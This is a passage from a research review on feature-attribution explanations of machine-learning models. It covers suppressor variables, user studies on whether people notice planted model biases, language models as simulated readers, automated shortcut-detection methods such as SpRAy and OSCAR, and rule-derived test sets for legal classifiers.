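Unrealistic inputs are also a problem for images, because attribution methods often black out regions to simulate their absence. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". When areas irrelevant to the diagnosis are masked, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They train a small correction to the network's outputs so that those for masked images agree better with those for the originals. With this correction, LIME and SHAP ranked features more accurately on brain scans by one standard measure. However, the attributions then describe the corrected network,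 and an auditor may need to know about the uncorrected network that is in use.

A developer can also exploit such weaknesses on purpose, to build a model whose explanations conceal its use of race or gender.

### Suppressor variables

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still make a sound model look flawed. Suppose that a model has to predict the weight *y* of a parcel's contents. It receives the total weight, x₁ = y + d, and the weight of the empty box, x₂ = d. If light and heavy contents are equally likely to go into any box, the weight of the box tells us nothing about *y* on its own. Yet the best model is

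x₁ − x₂ = (y + d) − d = y,

which is always right. The box is a suppressor variable, as the watermark on the cats and dogs may have been for some networks.

SHAP gives the box weight a score. If contents average 4 kg and boxes 1 kg, then for a parcel weighing 8 kg in total with a 3 kg box, the total weight scores 8 − 5 = 3 and the box weight scores −(3 − 1) = −2. If the contents and box weights follow normal distributions with the same spread, the summary bar for box weight is about 71 percent as long as the bar for total weight. A reader who checked whether each feature was related to the contents' weight would find no link for box weight, and might think its long bar indicated a spurious signal.

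Other definitions of importance bring the score closer to zero but don't eliminate it. With the same spreads, the observational version of SHAP gives the box −0.25 instead of −2. Rawal and colleagues measure how much knowing a feature's value should change one's prediction of the model's output, rather than how much altering the feature changes the output. If each feature is known half the time, their approach gives the box about −0.57. The choice of definition can also reverse a score's sign. In their example of a diabetes model, age lowers one patient's predicted risk by their measure but raises it according to SHAP.

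A defender of SHAP can argue that the score of −2 is correct because an attribution should describe the model, not the world, and the model does subtract the weight of the box. This is a good defence of SHAP's faithfulness, but it means that a high score for an apparently unrelated feature doesn't necessarily reveal a fault. A model that ignored the box would have a cleaner plot, but if the box and contents varied equally in weight, it would leave half the variation in the contents' weight unexplained.

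Unlike the failures of faithfulness, this problem disappears for a reader who knows the correct rule, because she can see that the model should subtract the box. It is more serious for a reader with only a rough idea of which features should matter. If a network that reads X-rays gives weight to scanner type, it may be using the scanner to guess which hospital the patient came from, or to correct for differences in brightness between machines. Either use can give scanner type a large attribution, and a reader with only common knowledge about bones cannot tell which use produced it.

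## What people notice in explanations, and what they need to know

Readers may overlook a flaw even when a faithful attribution shows it plainly. Researchers have tested this with data scientists, clinicians and members of the public. Most of these experiments varied the explanation but not the readers' knowledge, so they are better evidence on whether people notice flaws than on what people need to know to notice them.

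*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), an early test, asked people to classify alerts before and after they saw SHAP values and found no significant change in their accuracy. Their written comments suggested that, besides the facts of the case, they relied mainly on the model's confidence score.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted faults in census data and trained models on it to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They gave 11 data scientists the data, a model and plots. Five participants had SHAP plots, and the other six had plots of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one function per feature, so plotting each function shows exactly how the model works. The participants then answered questions that touched on six problems.

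| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The age of some high earners replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Training data from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements from | 8 of 11 |

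On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Noticing the last two requires only some general caution about machine learning. For the other four, participants noticed something in 11 of 44 chances. This is low given that each question named the affected feature and Kaur and colleagues counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success.

One participant reading a GAM plot saw the spike in income at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding that it made sense. Missing domain knowledge doesn't explain this well, since anyone can see that people of 38 should not earn far more than people of 37 or 39. An unfaithful explanation doesn't account for it either, because the participant was looking at a GAM plot.

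Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features look like the most important ones. These participants were less confident in the model, but no more likely to voice suspicions and no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model ready for deployment. One participant with a rearranged SHAP chart listed a college education, a full-time job in the private sector, a civilian spouse and white race, and wrote that this "indicates high income which makes actual sense".

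Only 5.6 percent of participants could accurately say what the score axis meant in a single-case plot, and only 1.9 percent could do so for a summary plot. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. That correlation is with machine learning experience, though, not with knowledge of what determines income.

Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group without plots, but a later experiment with 119 participants did. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found that practitioners with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17 percent less accurate about the data and the model. They suggest this is due to bounded rationality, the tendency to save effort by settling for an answer that seems good enough. The tools may have replaced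 checks that the practitioners would otherwise have made.

### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

Wang and Yin (2021) compared two tasks in *Are Explanations Helpful?* to find out whether explanations work better on familiar subjects. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83 percent said they knew more about the reoffending task.

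Each participant made 32 predictions, saw the model's answer each time, and could then change their own. A control group saw only the model's answer, while each of the other groups also saw one of four types of explanation: each feature's importance, each feature's contribution towards or against the answer (as in a SHAP bar chart), similar past cases, or changes that would have reversed the answer. Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it only as much as it deserved. Many of the explanations achieved none of these aims on the forest task, but feature contributions achieved more of them on the reoffending task.

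This suggests that attributions are more useful to people who have some idea of what should matter. But the tasks used different data and features, which might explain some of the difference. The pilot study measured how much people thought they knew, and people can hold strong but wrong opinions about crime. Wang and Yin also did not test whether anyone could find a planted flaw.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that LIME explanations changed users' own views about which information matters. The change was uneven, which they interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with one's existing beliefs. Someone who reads explanations of a flawed model could therefore adopt its flaw.

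### Gender, and universities that reveal gender

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) varied knowledge more directly. Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which acted as a proxy (a feature that carries information about another feature), and their model was biased against applicants from women's colleges.

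Each participant judged two batches of ten applicants. In each batch, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution, while others saw only the prediction. Between the batches, the researchers told everyone that the model's favourable predictions were unevenly divided between men and women. They also told some of the participants who saw universities how closely each university was linked to gender, and told the others only that models can rely on proxies.

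In the first batch, the charts helped participants notice bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. Participants who saw universities became significantly more aware of the unfairness after learning about both the bias and the link between university and gender. When they also had the chart, part of this information was enough.

This is good evidence that readers need outside knowledge. A long bar for university looks like a flaw only to someone who knows what the university reveals. But the researchers also told participants that the model was biased, which is what an auditor would be trying to find out, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing about the universities alone would have been enough.

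Noticing the bias did not ensure fairer decisions. With the charts alone, participants accepted more of the model's biased predictions, whether or not they thought the model was unfair. The disclosures had a better effect on participants who saw universities, who then made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group.

### Clinicians and misleading models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who did have the relevant knowledge. They read descriptions of several patients with acute respiratory failure, each with test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

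The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, with 73.0 percent accuracy. They assessed six more with a model's predictions, and the model was systematically biased for three of these. About half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of images. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline without AI, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
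|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit but provides no good evidence of one.

The researchers had tried to make the fault easy to see. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour said in an interview in The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model.

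One possible reason medical knowledge was not enough is that a heat map shows which part of an image affected the output but not how. A clinician who saw highlighted bone still had to work out that the model might be responding to a sign of age. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which are few examples from which to recognise a pattern. Some may have found the explanations odd but followed the predictions anyway. The study would not have detected this because it mainly measured the accuracy of their diagnoses.

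Attributions also seem to add little to predictions from ordinary medical models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5 percent, not a significant further gain. The experiment was one of only eight studies, 15.7 percent of the total, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

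### Unfair models and existing beliefs about fairness

Members of the public have done better at recognising a model that discriminates by sex. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied 818 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They saw explanations of a model that used people's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to give them loans. The model was much more likely to recommend loans to men.

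In the first part of the study, 438 participants each saw one of six displays from five tools. The SHAP waterfall and force plots, the LIME chart and the ELI5 table show each feature's contribution. Ceteris-paribus profiles show how the output would change if one feature changed. Anchors gives if-then rules. Kaufman and colleagues measured comprehension by asking what the model had decided, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the decision each way. The table gives the average scores.

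| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Participants who understood a display better tended to trust the model less, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). Perceived bias accounted for most of this correlation. Those who understood the display better perceived more bias, which was associated with lower trust. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust apart from the link through perceived bias.

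The comprehension questions were easier to answer with some displays than with others. Ceteris-paribus profiles don't give explicit values for how much each feature contributed, so participants had to infer them. When Kaufman and colleagues added these values, comprehension and perceived bias rose and trust fell, which supports a causal link between comprehension and the other two.

In another experiment, some participants saw explanations of a fairer model, which recommended loans at similar rates for men and women and for older and younger people. They perceived less bias than those who saw the unfair model, by 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the unfair model would perceive more bias than a random person who saw the fairer one about 59 percent of the time. A further experiment kept the unfair model and changed only the display. Participants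 perceived 0.27 standard deviations less bias with a more complex display, which had extra plots that appeared under the mouse pointer, than with a simplified one. The display's design therefore affected perceived bias almost as much as the model's fairness did.

Participants may have recognised the unfairness mainly because they already believed that sex should not decide who gets a loan. One question was whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors". Anyone who saw sex in the list could answer this without reading its score. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that seeing gender may have primed people to perceive bias, and some participants called even the fair model discriminatory. Participants also had a clue that didn't depend on attributions, because one of the seven scenarios compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and the model approved only one of them.

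The difference between the fair and unfair models suggests that the scores had some influence. But participants' own interests were more strongly related to their judgements. When they expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them, their trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher and they perceived the model as less biased, by 0.98 standard deviations.

Believing that a model should not use race helps little if the display hides that it does. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam for lawyers and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts everyone will pass (94.8 percent).

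The study's 83 participants reviewed eight candidates, each with the model's prediction. One group saw little besides the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics plus histograms and profiles of similar candidates. The extra material was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. Such content, which makes a model more persuasive without helping anyone evaluate it, is called "trust junk".

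The group with the most material agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the other two groups. Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least material. The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker, since the groups differed significantly on racial fairness but not on gender, overall bias or ethics. In the group with the least material, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group fully described the model's rule.

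Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature-importance scores, so they did not test attributions. A SHAP chart would probably have exposed this model immediately. With absent features drawn from background data, only race and gender would have had nonzero scores, and most readers would object to the model using either. The chart would have looked just as clear if the model had used only class rank and ignored the candidates' other results, but a reader would have to know something about what predicts success in the exam to object to that.

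### How few studies vary knowledge

Few of these experiments directly test the effect of expertise. The most direct test gives some readers knowledge that others lack while keeping the model and the attribution the same. Goyal and colleagues came close to this, and Adebayo and colleagues did something similar when they told only some of their 200 participants about possible spurious signals. In both studies, though, the extra information pointed towards the flaw, whereas an auditor with domain knowledge knows how the task should work but still has to find the flaw.

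*The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* came closer to supplying that kind of knowledge. It examined the effect of giving users of an AI system for peer-to-peer lending domain knowledge identified by experts. *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on adding domain knowledge to explanations, reports that the added knowledge improved users' task performance and their assessment of the explanations. However, people can make better lending decisions without discovering which condition a model gets wrong.

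Studies that compare experts with laypeople are harder to interpret, because experts may also differ in age, confidence or motivation. The groups can also be very small. An experiment on assessing stroke survivors' movements, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, had seven therapists and ten laypeople. Baer and colleagues cite a larger body of work, including a study of bird identification in which incorrect explanations reduced accuracy most among non-experts. That result suggests that knowledge helps people resist a bad explanation, which is a different skill from using a good explanation to discover a bad model.

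We can learn even less about the role of prior knowledge from studies that measure only trust. People may distrust a sound model, or recognise a flaw and still follow the model's advice. The medical review includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and understandability, but such ratings don't show whether the clinicians would notice a faulty model. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

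Self-reported trust can also differ from behaviour. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) distinguish self-reported trust from reliance, which is whether people follow the advice. They also examine users' domain knowledge, but only knowledge they already had, so any difference it makes is open to the same doubts as a comparison between experts and laypeople.

| Study | What varied | Direct evidence on the need for knowledge? |
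|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Warning about spurious signals | Partly |
| Goyal and colleagues | Facts about the bias and the proxy | Partly |
| Wang and Yin | Familiarity of the task | Indirect |
| Kaur and colleagues | Tool, and whether the charts were correct | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Presence of explanations, and bias of the model | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Display, and fairness of the model | No |
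| Correll and colleagues | Amount of extra material | No |

Some recent experiments try to remove the influence of prior knowledge instead of varying it. Baer and colleagues did so with their unlabelled curves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) asked people to predict a biased model's answers on photographs of huskies and wolves. The model got the animal wrong in half of the examples, so participants who relied only on their knowledge of animals would do badly. This is a good way to test whether an explanation conveys what a model does, but it can't measure how much knowledge a person would need to call the model's behaviour a flaw.

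People can also predict a model's answers without knowing its rule. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked how it worked.

A more decisive experiment would give one group the complete rule, a second group a list of the relevant features, and a third group neither. All three would look for missing and distorted conditions in the same networks, with and without attributions. The welfare benefit would suit this experiment well because participants are unfamiliar with its thresholds and a researcher can train networks with known faults.

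### Artificial readers

Such an experiment would need many participants, so researchers have tried replacing human readers with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained an algorithm to detect faults like those planted by Kaur and colleagues. It detected incorrectly filled-in missing values with 63.2 percent accuracy when given SHAP values from only a few cases, and with 100 percent accuracy when given enough cases. When given only the model's predictions, it was at most 67.3 percent accurate.

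The SHAP values therefore contained evidence of the kind of fault that most of the 11 data scientists had missed. But the algorithm had learned from labelled examples of the fault, as had the classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained on heat maps.

*CoAX* (2026) models the strategies people use to read attribution charts. The study tested this approach with 335 participants, who predicted an AI's decisions about wine quality, income or forest cover. It excluded another 165 people, a third of the total, who failed a basic test of reading the display. A simulated reader based on the remaining participants would probably be too competent to represent the general public.

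Language models are more flexible, since they can read a chart, follow instructions and explain their answers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on adapted versions of five human studies. It measured how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched people's, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The average across all models and studies was 0.65.

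Kenny and colleagues compare the models to badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. If people's average results with explanations *i* and *j* are *H*ᵢ and *H*ⱼ, and the language model's averages are off by *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ, it is certain to rank the two explanations correctly if

|eᵢ − eⱼ| < |Hᵢ − Hⱼ|.

The difference in people's scores between types of explanation can be small. In one of the studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels and scored 63.6 percent with one type of explanation and 61.4 percent with another. If a language model overestimated scores for the second type by three points more than for the first, it would rank the two types in the wrong order.

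The study closest to auditing had 70 healthcare professionals try to improve a classifier by changing its training data. They used SHAP importance scores with decision rules, information about the data, or both. The language models' rankings of the three explanations had an average correlation of 0.57 with the human ranking, and two of the models had a negative correlation. This is weak evidence of agreement because, with three items and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order would score at least 0.5 half the time.

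Another difficulty is that a language model that already knows a subject is a poor substitute for a reader without domain knowledge. Kenny and colleagues also used two tasks from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which studied how people combine AI advice with their own beliefs. On the text classification task, the language models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help.

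Hiding the meaning of the task can reduce the problem. For the study of learning, Kenny and colleagues invented new data and called the features x1, x2 and so on, so that the language models could not rely on remembered facts. Researchers could use the same method to vary knowledge, by giving the welfare-benefit rule to some copies of a language model and only unnamed features to others. However, none of the five studies tested whether readers notice a hidden flaw in a model's rule, so researchers would first have to check the language models' results against people's. Kenny and colleagues likewise present language models as a complement to user testing.

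## Automated searches for shortcuts and tests written from the rule

People who read attributions one chart at a time often miss flaws, and nobody can read the charts for a whole dataset. Some researchers therefore use software to compare thousands of attributions and find recurring patterns, so no one has to guess in advance what a flaw looks like. Others write test cases from what they know about the correct rule and count the model's mistakes. Both approaches still require outside knowledge, but at different points.

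### Grouping heat maps by similarity

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag on the horse pictures by looking at individual heat maps, which they call laborious and costly. To cover all the images of a class, they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. The software draws a heat map for every image in the class, using LRP.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same low resolution.
3. It measures how similar each pair of maps is.
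4. It works out from these similarities whether the maps fall into separate groups, a technique called spectral clustering.
5. It places the maps on a two-dimensional chart, with similar maps close together, and a person looks at examples from each group.

For the fourth step, put the similarities in a table *W* with a row and a column for each map. Let *D* be a table with the row sums of *W* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the simplest version, the software calculates the eigenvalues of

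L = D − W,

which are the numbers λ for which some list of values *v*, not all zero, satisfies Lv = λv. If the maps form *k* groups with no similarity between them, exactly *k* eigenvalues are zero. If the groups are slightly similar, the first *k* eigenvalues are small and the next one is much larger. This jump is the eigengap.

Suppose maps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do maps 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups, and the eigenvector for 0.4, (1, 1, −1, −1), puts maps 1 and 2 in one group and maps 3 and 4 in the other.

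For the flawed horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups of maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted wooden hurdles and other signs of riding, and the other two highlighted the tag, one on upright pictures and the other on wide ones. For the neural network, large eigengaps led the researchers to aeroplanes, where they found the border padding they had missed by hand. They confirmed the finding by padding the pictures differently, which changed the network's output considerably.

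Lapuschkin and colleagues describe SpRAy both as "semi-automated" and as summarising a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The first description is more accurate, because the software treats the hurdles and the tag alike. A person has to notice what the maps in a group have in common and decide whether it is a proper reason to answer "horse". That decision is easy for the tag but harder for the hurdles, which aren't part of a horse but would be a fair clue if the task were to recognise pictures of riding.

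SpRAy also assumes that a model behaves differently on images with the spurious signal than on clean ones, as *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) points out. The horse pictures fit this assumption well because only a fifth of them have the tag. If every picture had it, the maps might form a single group and nothing would stand out. *Ensuring medical AI safety* adds that SpRAy is limited to signals in a well-defined place, so it would probably not find a difference in sharpness or contrast. Researchers can also group the relevance scores of a network's inner layers, which describe an image more abstractly than its pixels do.

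The procedure has changed little since 2019. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) describes programs that carry it out, one each for computing the attributions, clustering them and viewing the results.

### Comparison with a balanced model

A person looking at a SpRAy group has to judge whether a highlighted region is suspicious. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replace this judgement with a comparison between models. Their method, OSCAR, starts from an attribute that ought not to affect the answer, such as a patient's sex, and uses three networks:

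- the **audited network**, which predicts a diagnosis, for example
- the **attribute network**, which predicts the patient's sex from the same kind of image
- the **reference network**, which predicts the diagnosis but learned from data in which the disease was about equally common in men and women.

OSCAR draws an attribution map for every test image and every network, divides the maps into regions, and ranks the regions of each map by importance. The median rank of each region across all images gives one overall ranking per network. If the audited network relies on signs of sex, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network more than the reference network can explain. The measure of this is a partial correlation. Write r(A, S) for the correlation between the rankings of the audited and attribute networks, and r(A, R) and r(S, R) for their correlations with the reference ranking.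 The partial correlation is

[r(A, S) − r(A, R) × r(S, R)] / √([1 − r(A, R)²] × [1 − r(S, R)²]).

If r(A, S) is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47. To check whether chance could explain such a value, the software shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled rankings agree as strongly.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces (hair colour and gender), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs and sex) and brain scans (Alzheimer's disease and sex). They made the audited networks' training data extremely unbalanced. For example, only 25 of 10,000 face pictures showed blond men, and 25 showed women with other hair colours. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

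The permutation test probably makes these results look more certain than they are. Neighbouring regions of a smooth heat map have similar ranks, and shuffling them separately destroys this similarity, so the test underestimates how often strong agreement occurs by chance. Better evidence comes from networks trained on increasingly balanced data. As the researchers raised the number of pictures in each rare group from 25 to 2,000, the partial correlation fell, becoming negative for faces and moving towards zero for X-rays.

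They also used the results to correct the networks without retraining. They weakened the internal features in regions associated with sex or gender and strengthened those in regions associated with the task. For comparison, they applied the same weights in the wrong places. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the combination of label and sex or gender that the network classified worst.

| Images and network | Uncorrected | Corrected | Weights in the wrong places |
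|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

OSCAR clearly located something important in the face pictures. Its X-ray results are much weaker, perhaps because signs of a patient's sex are spread across the whole image.

OSCAR requires domain knowledge before it draws any map, because someone has to suspect the attribute, obtain labels for it, and assemble balanced data for the reference network. That person can also compare the audited network's accuracy across groups, as Achara and colleagues did first. The drop in accuracy for the rare groups exposed the shortcut, and OSCAR then located it in the image. OSCAR can do this even if no one can see the cue, which matters for brain scans because clinicians generally can't tell a patient's sex from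 them.

Finding information about sex in a network would not have been enough to show that the network relied on it. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of the balanced face network almost as well as from those of the most biased one. The reference network can also have faults. If it and the audited network both relied on a hospital tag unrelated to sex, the partial correlation would filter out the tag along with everything else they shared.

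### Several patterns for one attribute

Because OSCAR averages over a whole dataset, it can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the partial correlation separately for each image. They split it into contributions from each region and do the same for the agreement between the audited and reference networks, which gives each image a shortcut map and a task map. They then sort these pairs of maps into groups, usually eight, using either K-means, which puts each image in a single group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which can describe an image as a mixture of several.

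The experiments added three datasets to the faces and X-rays: birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue slides from different medical centres, and skin lesions from different collections. The network's error rate differed between groups of images. In one group of face pictures, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair.

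The researchers tested whether the groups could help an auditor find mistakes. They estimated each group's error rate on half the test images and used it to rank the other half. The top-ranked fifth of those images contained well over a fifth of the errors for all five datasets. This can save an auditor time, but the ranking requires correct answers for the first half. An auditor who had those answers and the gender labels could also have checked the blond men directly.

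Achara and colleagues then changed the internal features as before. One X-ray network's accuracy differed by 36.9 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of diagnosis and sex. Five rounds of correction reduced this gap by 20.3 points and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. Covering the supposed shortcut regions in the images had less consistent effects. On the tissue slides, it widened the gap by 4 to 10 points, possibly because staining and scanner settings affect the whole slide.

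The shortcut maps are also easy to misread, because a bright spot does not necessarily mark something the audited network used. A region can score highly because it was more important than expected to both the audited and attribute networks, or because it was less important than expected to both.

Despite the many groups, the method looks for only one attribute at a time, and someone has to name it beforehand. Achara and colleagues suggest first running a program that searches for subsets of images with high error rates, then testing the attributes those subsets share. That would reduce the guesswork, but the program would need the correct answers to count errors.

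### From a wrong answer back to the training images

These searches examine test images, so they can't find a signal that the test images lack. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which described the sheep and the red patch, avoids this limitation by drawing the map on a training image.

The method starts with a test image, usually one that the network gets wrong, and looks for the training images that most influenced the answer. Let L be the network's loss on an image, a number that is larger the worse its answer. Let ∇L be the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect on L of a small change in each weight. The influence score is

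S = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image)).

A training step that improves the answer for the training image also improves it for the test image if S is close to 1, and makes it worse if S is negative. The method then calculates how S changes with each pixel of the training image and draws the result as a heat map.

For a sheep that the network misclassified as a cow, the most influential training images showed sheep with the patch, and the maps highlighted the patch. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* also reports that the patch received more importance as the researchers added it to a larger share of the training images and the network came to depend on it more.

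A separate check used 1,000 pairs of training and test images. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring 20 percent of the pixels in each training image, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and trained a small network on the result for one step. The loss on the paired test image fell by an average of 0.078. When they kept a random 20 percent instead, it rose by an average of 0.083. The maps therefore identify pixels that affect what the network learns, at least over a single step.

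Once the map shows the red square, an auditor can easily see that it doesn't belong. But she needs to know that the animal is a sheep to recognise that the model's answer is wrong. She also needs the training images, which people outside the company that built a model often can't get.

### Writing the rule down as tests

The dedicated test sets for the welfare benefit revealed faults that SHAP plots did not. Steging and colleagues developed them into a general method, which they compare to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks one component at a time with inputs whose correct outputs are known. In its 2023 version, the Tailored Rationale Evaluation and Improvement method has four steps:

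1. Measure the model's performance on an ordinary test set, and continue if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge to design test sets that each target one part of the correct rule.
3. Measure the model's performance on these test sets.
4. If the model does badly on any of them, design new training data with that result in mind and retrain it.

The second and fourth steps use domain knowledge, the second before anyone has seen how the model behaves. Nobody has to judge whether an attribution seems odd, because the test set contains the right answers.

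### Dutch tort law

In 2021, Steging and colleagues applied the first three steps to a real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair damage caused to someone else. The duty to repair requires five conditions: someone suffered damage, the act caused it, the act was unlawful, the act is imputable to the person who committed it (through fault, by law or by common opinion), and, if the person violated a statutory duty, that duty was meant to prevent such damage. Ten yes-or-no features describe a case, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair applies in 112 of them.

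The imputability test set consists of the 128 cases in which all the other conditions hold. The right answer is "no duty" in 16 of these, so a network that ignored imputability would still score 87.5 percent.

Networks trained on about 35 percent of the possible cases scored 98 to 99 percent on general tests but 91 to 94 percent on the imputability set. The network with three hidden layers largely ignored the imputability condition. Its mean output was 0.875 where the condition was false and the output should have been 0.

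The published figures fit together only loosely. An output of 0.875 corresponds to 14 wrong answers in 16 cases, but this network's average accuracy of 91.45 percent implies about 11. Even 11 would be a serious fault, and the general test hides it for the same reason as in the welfare benefit. Of the 912 cases without a duty to repair, only 16 depend on imputability alone. Half the cases in a general test have no duty, so a network that ignored imputability and made no other mistakes would score

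1 − ½ × 16/912 ≈ 99.1 percent.

The training data had the same weakness. It covered 35.35 percent of all possible cases, which matches all 112 cases with a duty plus 250 different cases without one. On average, 250 such cases would include only four or five of the 16 that isolate imputability, leaving 11 or 12 that the network had never seen. It got about that many wrong, so it may have memorised the few it saw and learned nothing general from them. When Steging and colleagues trained on all possible cases, the two smaller networks made no mistakes, but the researchers point out that a lookup table would then do just as well.

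### The right to a fair trial

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023), in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, used all four steps on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had already written the article out as a hierarchy of questions. The hierarchy has 32 yes-or-no facts about a case at the bottom and five issues at the top, and the court can find a violation only if all five issues are true. Experts would have had to annotate real judgments by hand to extract these facts, so the researchers generated artificial cases.

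They trained a network on 5,000 cases and tested each issue separately, with the other four always true. They then retrained it on 5,000 new cases in which every case without a violation failed exactly one issue, as in type B data. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100 for a perfect network and about 0 for one that guesses. Each figure is an average over 100 repetitions.

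| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The original network was much sounder than the welfare-benefit networks, and its weaknesses were in the two most complex issues. Retraining reduced these weaknesses considerably and raised the ordinary score slightly, whereas it had made the welfare-benefit networks a little less accurate.

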